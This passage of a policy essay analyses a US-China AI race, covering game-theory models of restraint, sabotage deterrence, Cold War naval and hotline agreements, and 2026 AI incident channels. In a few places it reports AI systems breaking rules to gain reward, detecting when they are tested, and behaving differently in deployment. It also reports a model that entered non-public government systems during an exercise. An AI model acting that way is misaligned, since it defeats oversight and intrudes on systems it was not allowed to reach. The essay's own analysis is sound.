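Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but rely less on the premises. The first risk they identify is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win a race and it may not be the one that started it. They argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, since it has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but that American talk of a race could push it into one.

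They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would launch a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a program, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the target country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

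They also describe several ways war could start without anyone bombing a data center. Automation could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. An undetected cyberattack could leave one side confident in weapons that no longer work. A state falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. This last possibility counts against the claim that an American lead deters war, because the lead would cause the danger.

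Rendall and colleagues consider the third risk, loss of control, potentially far worse than the others. Developers reward an AI system for what it does in training but mostly can't tell why it does so, and it may behave differently once it is in use. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Leading models can also often detect when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A race would take time and people away from work on this problem, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to allow more time for safety work.

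One of their remedies, sharing research on how to keep AI under control, needs no treaty. No country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This is a useful precedent because the two countries were still competing over the weapons themselves. But permissive action links don't make a warhead more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI system follow orders reliably could also make it a better weapon. Officials would have to judge which safety research they could share without improving a rival's weapons.

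### A game of trust

Even a government that recognizes all these risks has to consider what its rival will do. Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The illustrative numbers below show how much one country values each outcome.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

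If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than 2/3. A government that is 70 percent confident that its rival will hold back should do the same, while one that is only 60 percent confident should race. In this situation, known as a trust dilemma, both sides do best by holding back together, but each will do so only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

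An intelligence agency could lower the threshold by detecting a secret project early enough for its own country to start again and partly catch up. Holding back alone might then be worth 1 instead of 0. In that case, holding back would be worth 3*p* + 1 on average, and the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. It would fall because misplaced trust would do less harm, even though the rival would be no more trustworthy.

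In any game of this kind, the threshold is L/(L + G). L is what a country loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races, and G is what it gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival also holds back. In the first version of the game, L is 2 and G is 1. National security institutions could therefore make restraint easier by reducing L through early warning and stronger defenses, and by raising G through evidence that a hasty project would endanger its own sponsor.

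Katzke and Futerman's payoffs favor restraint much more. A government gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) The government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why they say checks on compliance could be far from perfect. But the threshold is low because the gap between 10 and 2 is large, and someone less worried about superintelligence would choose a smaller gap.

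Fear of catastrophe does not guarantee restraint. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If the government cares only about its own survival, it will build the superintelligence. If better intelligence brought the 20 percent estimate below 10, the same government would hold back.

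Trust becomes irrelevant if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2 on average, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, whatever the value of *p*. Early warning doesn't change this, because it raises the value of holding back only to 3*p* + 1, which is still less than racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and both end up worse off than if neither had. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses this game to introduce the AI competition.

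The dispute is over which game matches the real situation, and arithmetic can't settle it. How much someone values racing alone depends on whether they expect a hurried superintelligence to escape control or to give its builder a safe monopoly. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, in effect think that China's payoff is closer to the 5. The two countries may also disagree about which game they are in, and a race will start if even one government believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

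### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The American Enterprise Institute replied that a pause by one country would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. Wu's plan is also evidence against the claim that nobody in China is racing, although a company's ambitions are not the same as a government's.

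*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a moratorium conflicts with a country's self-interest. Two countries each choose to pause or race. Racing brings extra speed, but if the racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both. The researchers based that figure on surveys of AI experts.

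A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe harms both countries by *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. The model also includes the gap in ability between the two countries and a measure of uncertainty, σ, about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

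| Conditions | A country pauses if its rival pauses | A country pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. If *C* is below 1.6, that gain is enough to make both countries race. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

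An unequal race can have another result, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose one country is so far ahead that it would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With the other conditions as in the first row, the leader does better by pausing even if its rival races. But the country behind keeps racing unless *C* exceeds about 3.9, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. This partly supports the fear that restraint would help China, but in the model the leader should still pause.

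The thresholds are lower when the winner's advantage is smaller, so a country that felt secure in second place would be more willing to pause. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* supports a low value for *W*. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue there that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat", partly because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. However, they favor American leadership in AI and looser regulation at home, and by "restraint" they mean fewer military commitments abroad, not avoiding the race.

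Despite the paper's title, its model describes a slow, careful race better than a ban. In the model, two countries that pause still develop superintelligence eventually, and one of them still wins, but without the risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, and they assume that both assign the same harm, *C*, to catastrophe. No one can measure that harm. A reader who takes human extinction seriously might set *C* in the hundreds, which makes pausing the better choice in the model, while one who doesn't might set it at 1, which makes racing better.

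Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, but they rely mostly on events from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. Trump's policy of dominance is evidence against this trend. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. Leonard Dung also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, so the two papers are not fully independent support for restraint.

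### Support from people with defense careers

Roussel and colleagues name three signers of the October 2025 statement: the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Their signatures show concern among technologists, but they aren't evidence of what people in the defense establishment think.

Former officials have expressed related worries. Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, published the report *Technology Roulette* in 2018. Its subtitle refers to "loss of control as many militaries pursue technological superiority". Katzke and Futerman use Danzig's phrase for the gamble of building a superintelligence without agreement that its makers can control it. In 2023 Henry Kissinger, a former national security adviser and secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defense, published the article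 "The Path to AI Arms Control".

None of this is a call for the Pentagon to replace its mission. As Rendall and colleagues note, Allison has also written that the United States "can compete—and win". A person can want agreed limits on the most dangerous uses of AI and still want to lead in the rest.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

If racing alone really is worth 5, warning is not enough to prevent a race, but a threat might be. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It is based on their expectation that states will sabotage any rival project that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence. In the game above, a threat that reduced the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust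 dilemma.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how deterrence might work. A state could start with small cyberattacks on a rival's AI project and move to more severe sabotage if the rival continued. Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. They think projects are vulnerable because the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips. Governments would also discuss red lines and gradually add ways to verify what each other was doing.

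Critics doubt that the threat would work or be safe. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack, and a country that expected an attack would have a reason to finish sooner. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had made similar objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought the threat might fail to deter a country, because it would lose about as much by stopping its own program as by having a rival destroy it.

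Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. They argue that the instability critics see in MAIM comes from the race itself. Governments will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone recommends it, so clear signals are better than improvised attacks. They add that deterrence can work without precise red lines, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

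The temptation probably exists, but that doesn't mean governments should build a policy around it. The proposed red line is already hard to identify. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may be an early stage of AI improving itself. A foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where it does all of it.

The two sides also give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI systems so that nobody is tempted to strike first. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects. To avoid a race, the Pentagon would have to decide which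 side is right before it spent money on protection.

Sabotage might be the easiest form of restraint for defense institutions to accept, because it uses skills they already have. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centers. But the same attack could stop a reckless project or merely hold back a competitor. Officials could call it race-avoidance only if the threat made rivals slow down rather than hide their work and hurry.

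Under Mazarr's alternative, the United States and China would first formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and public to withstand attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue for making AI systems resilient instead of racing all-out. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. If it arrived suddenly, leaders might find it very hard to keep a promise not to attack.

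### What remains without superintelligence

The main objection to this argument is that defense officials can't plan around a machine that may never exist. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely enough to matter. That is true, but it won't persuade officials who think the probability is close to zero. For them, the case has to rest on ordinary accidents and on wars that start or spread by mistake.

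Without superintelligence, much of the case for avoiding the race no longer holds. Nobody would gain an advantage decisive enough to be worth a preventive war, and threats of sabotage would have no purpose. The case for a moratorium would also lose its basis, which is the enormous harm a catastrophe would do.

Smaller wars could still draw in the great powers and escalate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) calculates this risk by multiplying the rate of such wars by the chances that great powers become involved, that the conflict then escalates, and that efforts to calm it fail. The last factor can make a large difference. If leaders calm 99 out of 100 such crises and AI reduces that to 98, the risk of a great-power war doubles. These figures are only illustrative, since Kempkey and colleagues estimate the direction of each change but not its size.

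No Cold War proxy conflict became a direct war between the great powers, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high and that leaders managed it successfully. They had hours to decide, could talk to each other, recognized each other's nuclear red lines, and could restrain or disown the forces they supported. Even AI no smarter than its operators could shorten the time for decisions and make it harder to disown an attack, although it might also help leaders manage crises. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decisions were biased toward aggressive escalation.

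The risk of accidents also remains. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are inevitable in some complex technologies. Jackson argues that a country should measure its success with AI by its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. According to RAND's summary of the paper, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is better at avoiding and recovering from failures. An institution that aims to win the race could accept this argument, because safety is part of how a country wins over a longer period.

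Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a broader case against giving up safety rules to win the race. Abiri argues that this policy depends on three false promises: that it will produce a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. On the first, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That figure is from 2025, and a small gap on tests need not mean a small gap in military use. Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. Abiri's argument about safety is more convincing, since deregulation could make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, including a country's enemies, well before anyone builds superintelligence.

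If these are the only risks, countries also face different incentives for different choices. A country that builds a better AI system while its rival holds back may well come out ahead, so there is a real chance that general AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. But neither country benefits if its own untested weapon starts a war, or if a false alarm leads to a nuclear launch. An official who expects only today's kinds of AI failure could therefore still support a mission to prevent hasty deployment and give leaders more time in a crisis. That mission would leave most AI development alone, but it would conflict with Hegseth's orders whenever adequate testing took longer than 30 days, or when a weapon that worked well also made a war more likely.

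## The case for competing with safeguards, and the record of hotlines and military agreements

Some officials and scholars think race-avoidance should consist only of that limited mission. They expect the United States and China to keep competing over AI regardless of advice, and they want the institutions that run the competition to make it less dangerous. Armed forces would keep buying AI, but they would also agree with their rivals on how their machines should behave around each other, how to find out quickly what has gone wrong, and which decisions to leave to people.

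Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the most prominent official to argue for competing with safeguards. In a speech on November 10, 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of showing how two nations can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". Two months earlier, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). He also doubted there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, as reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

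This middle view does not depend on superintelligence, and it may require less trust than an agreement not to race. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes two analysts who seem to disagree about whether trust must come first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks an alert system doesn't require strategic trust first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, thinks substance will come only after the two sides have built trust.

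Both could be right, judging by the threshold from the trust dilemma, L/(L + G). Suppose a country gains 1 (G) from a working crisis line and loses 0.1 (L) if it sets one up and the rival never answers. It should go ahead if it sees at least a 9 percent chance that the rival will use the line properly. But a government that reports a failure in one of its best models reveals a weakness that a rival could exploit. If it loses 1 by reporting when the rival doesn't, and gains 1 when both report, the threshold rises to 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but they are a reason to expect governments to agree quickly to a channel and slowly on what to tell each other through it.

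### The navies' agreement of 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. Captains cut across the bows of aircraft carriers that were launching planes and could not safely turn. Crews pointed guns at passing ships, and pilots flew low over ships' decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew close to the carrier *Essex* and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

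Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970, when the Soviet navy was sending many more ships to distant waters. Naval officers did much of the negotiating. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

Most of the rules are simple enough for an officer on watch to remember. Ships must stay well clear of each other, and a ship shadowing another must not get in its way. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects toward them, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not practice attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Captains use flags, lights and sounds to tell each other what they are about to do, and the two navies added special signals to the standard international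 ones. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities at sea, such as missile tests, that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused. Captains therefore had to judge for themselves what "well clear" meant.

When officers thought the other side had broken a rule, they complained through the naval attachés in the two embassies. Once a year, admirals from both navies met to review each incident using photographs and charts.

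Officers valued the agreement because it protected their crews without limiting how many ships a navy could build, where those ships could sail, or what they could watch. A captain whose ship was being harassed had options besides giving way or threatening to fire, and could expect an admiral to raise the matter with the Soviets. The meetings were private, so neither side had much reason to perform for the public. The Soviet navy also liked dealing with the US Navy as an equal.

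American officials estimated that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Better political relations could explain the first part of that fall, but relations in the early 1980s were terrible. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, though in 1985 the two sides postponed one after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

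The agreement also had gaps. Its rules did little for submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. It also could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

This history is a partial answer to the argument that a fighting organization needs one clear aim. The US Navy carried out the agreement while preparing to sink the Soviet fleet, without apparent confusion about its purpose. But the task was small, and it never required the Navy to give up a ship. The agreement made the arms competition safer without limiting its size. The Soviet fleet kept growing after 1972, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration set out to build a 600-ship navy.

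### Hotlines and risk reduction centers

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took about half a day to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It carried text rather than voice, which gave leaders time to translate a message and think about their answer. Military staff at the Pentagon ran the American end and tested the link every hour.

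The link proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. He used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders where the planes were going and why, so that they would not mistake the flights for American intervention in the war.

A hotline can't stop a leader from lying. When President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline in 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help.

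The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, created by an agreement of September 1987, handle more routine messages, such as the warnings of missile launches and other notices that earlier and later treaties require. John Warner, by then a senator, had promoted the idea with Senator Sam Nunn. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defense. Because the centers exchange messages regularly, trained people are always on duty and both sides know the equipment works. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, its officials said they would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

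### Military channels with China

The United States and China have had similar arrangements for nearly 30 years, with worse results. In January 1998 their defense chiefs signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement set no rules for close encounters. The two governments also agreed that year to set up a direct line between their presidents.

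These channels were little help in the next two crises. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The fighter pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after their emergency landing. The American ambassador, a retired admiral, spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer his calls.

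The two militaries agreed on rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. These rules are close to those in the US-Soviet agreement, but contact between the two militaries has lacked the same continuity. China suspended military exchanges over American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it canceled the maritime meetings and two other sets of military talks. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon. The maritime meetings did not resume until April 2024.

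The Pentagon announced in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. The count began almost a year before the suspension, so the canceled meetings can't fully explain the increase. But officers on the two sides had no regular meeting to review the intercepts when they were happening more often.

American and Soviet officers treated their meetings as professional business that should continue through political disputes. China has treated military contact as part of the political relationship, and Chinese critics have compared safety rules for American surveillance near their coast to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. An AI channel that worked only while relations were good would fail when it was most needed.

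### Promises about military AI before 2026

In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI for clearly defined uses and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not, so it set expectations mainly among countries that were unlikely to fight each other.

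The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but American officials dropped that passage from the revised text. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting included the commitment.

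Neither country can check whether the other keeps this promise. It also covers only the final decision, which a leader could still make based on an AI system's false report of incoming missiles. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees new risks as AI spreads through the forces and decision-making of two nuclear powers, even if neither fully hands control of its nuclear weapons to machines. Still, neither side gave up anything it was known to want. The US Senate committee's draft rules would give the American commitment a basis in law.

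### The arrangements of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it, according to Lim and Kok. On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead economic negotiator, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

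Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit. On September 25 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

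Bessent gave more detail in his November speech, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these areas.

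Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave it unclear whether the agreement covers all military decisions or only major ones.

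Requiring a person to take part in "any" decision is much stricter than requiring one only for the launch of a "major" operation. The stricter rule would bar both countries from letting a drone choose its own targets once it loses contact with its operator. Under the narrower rule, a commander could approve an attack and leave thousands of later decisions to machines, and the Pentagon could carry on with most of its autonomous weapons.

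China's account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to communicate about AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua reported nothing about military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since governments often leave things out of these accounts. But Chinese officers have no public Chinese text of the understanding to follow, which makes it weaker than the nuclear statement of 2024.

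### An alert channel without known operators

The public record does not clearly show whether the SI Dialogue has met separately from the trade talks. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during those talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the White House's phrase "next exchange" implies that it counted them as an earlier exchange. Two months later, news reports disagreed about whether the dialogue had begun. Newsroom America reported Bessent as saying that it had, whereas Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported from the same speech that the two countries were still establishing it.

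As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes. Neither Bessent's CNBC remarks nor Xinhua's report on Shenzhen mentions a separate session there. The exchange may have been postponed, or the leaders' meeting may have replaced it. American and Chinese officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second before Biden left office, which gives some reason for caution.

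Less is public about the incident channel. EconoTimes found nothing on who would staff it, what kind of incident would require a message, or what either side should do after receiving one. Berkowitz had asked in September which incidents would count.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents, and in 1971 they agreed on some events that would require notification. Each had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk. A duty officer would still have needed judgment to apply these rules, but would have known roughly what to look for.

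A comparable list for AI could start with models that enter other countries' computer systems. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Australia is an American ally, but if a model had entered a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, officials there might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence operation. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, fears this kind of mistake because the United States and China have no shared standard for when to give notice or how to respond.

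An AI company might know about an incident before Washington did. The company would then have to tell Washington promptly so that Washington could warn China, but it might fear legal trouble or the loss of trade secrets. In the Cold War, the armed forces that caused an incident at sea also reported it. According to Lim and Kok, private companies have no part in the proposed system.

The Treasury may have become the public face of the arrangements because Bessent was already negotiating with He over trade. That gave the proposal a senior sponsor and a Chinese counterpart with access to Xi. But neither man commands armed forces or operates military AI, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt their work.

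The Pentagon has its own talks with China. On November 2 and 3, Cynthia Carras, the official responsible for China policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei in Washington. They discussed adding channels for managing crises and speeding up communication, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a Chinese defense spokesman described the aim as avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation".

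Officers also met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 under the 1998 maritime agreement. They reviewed how the two sides had applied the rules for air and sea encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The published accounts of the Washington and Shanghai meetings do not mention AI. The Pentagon has working contacts with the Chinese military, and Bessent has announced an understanding about military AI, but no public document connects the two. The Pentagon has not announced any instructions to its commanders on the Shenzhen understanding.

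The Pentagon could put AI on the agenda of the crisis communications group, name a duty office to receive alerts, and report incidents involving autonomous systems at the annual maritime meetings, all without creating a new agency. The officers who already attend these meetings would then know which system had failed and whom to call.

### Rules for machines that meet

The nearest AI equivalent of the 1972 agreement would cover encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft. In 2021, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the naval one. Militaries could agree on how a machine signals that it has no crew, how close it may come to another country's forces, and how to ask its owner to call it back.

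The naval rules would need some changes to cover uncrewed boats. A captain can obey an order to keep well clear as soon as it arrives, but an uncrewed boat can do so only if engineers have programmed it to recognize a foreign warship and testers have checked that it does so at night and in bad weather. Engineers would also have to define "well clear" in the software, so the fixed distance that American negotiators refused in 1972 might be hard to avoid.

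Agreed behavior would therefore become a requirement for design and testing. This weakens Bessent's claim that the Shenzhen understanding has "nothing to do with competition". A promise to involve people in military decisions can also slow those decisions, so American commanders could interpret the promise narrowly under the pressure Scharre described to keep up with a rival's machines. The Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided this difficulty because being free to harass rivals in peacetime gave a warship no important advantage in battle.

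As a compromise, militaries could require more caution from autonomous systems on peacetime patrols, where speed matters less and an accident could start a war, and relax the rules once fighting began. Each side would have to trust that the other's systems were in their peacetime settings. An inspector can't determine this by looking at the outside of a drone, but repeated encounters over several years would provide some evidence.

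### Whether safeguards make racing respectable

According to Lonergan, the 2026 arrangements would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, likewise expects the alert system to change little "in terms of actually dialling back competition".

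People who want to avoid the race could regard this as harmful. A president who can point to a hotline and a promise of human control may find it easier to refuse anything that would slow the competition. Officials may also take more risks if they think a phone call can contain the results. Some evidence fits this worry. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That same week, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

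Supporters of safeguards can answer that the race was under way before anyone proposed a channel. Trump wanted American dominance in AI from the start of his second term, and canceling the SI Dialogue would probably not change his mind. While the rivalry lasts, an accident is as dangerous to its opponents as to its supporters. The naval agreement could still help protect sailors in a close encounter in 1975, even though it had not shrunk the Soviet fleet.

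The Cold War also gives little support to the idea that modest safety measures crowd out larger ones. The hotline agreement came less than two months before the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms limits the day after Warner and Gorshkov signed the naval agreement. The smaller agreements did not prevent the larger ones, though the sequence does not prove that they helped, since better political relations may have produced all four.

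The reply is convincing on accidents and misunderstandings but much weaker on dangers that build up inside a laboratory. A government can use a hotline to report that a company has lost control of a model, but by then the warning may be too late to help. Only the planned exchange on testing models before release addresses such dangers directly, and it would not oblige anyone to delay a release.

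## Why defense and intelligence organizations resist a mandate for restraint

Armed forces give up little when they accept hotlines and rules for how ships pass each other. They would give up more under race-avoidance, because officials would sometimes have to delay or refuse a weapon that worked. Since the early 1970s, political scientists have studied how defense organizations respond to such demands, and most expect resistance. Generals and admirals, whom many of these scholars hold responsible, can't be the whole explanation, because in one recent dispute at the Pentagon the generals defended a program of restraint and the civilians above them cut it.

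### Routines, bargains and essence

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, is the usual starting point. It offers two alternatives to the common practice of explaining what a government does as if one rational person had chosen it.

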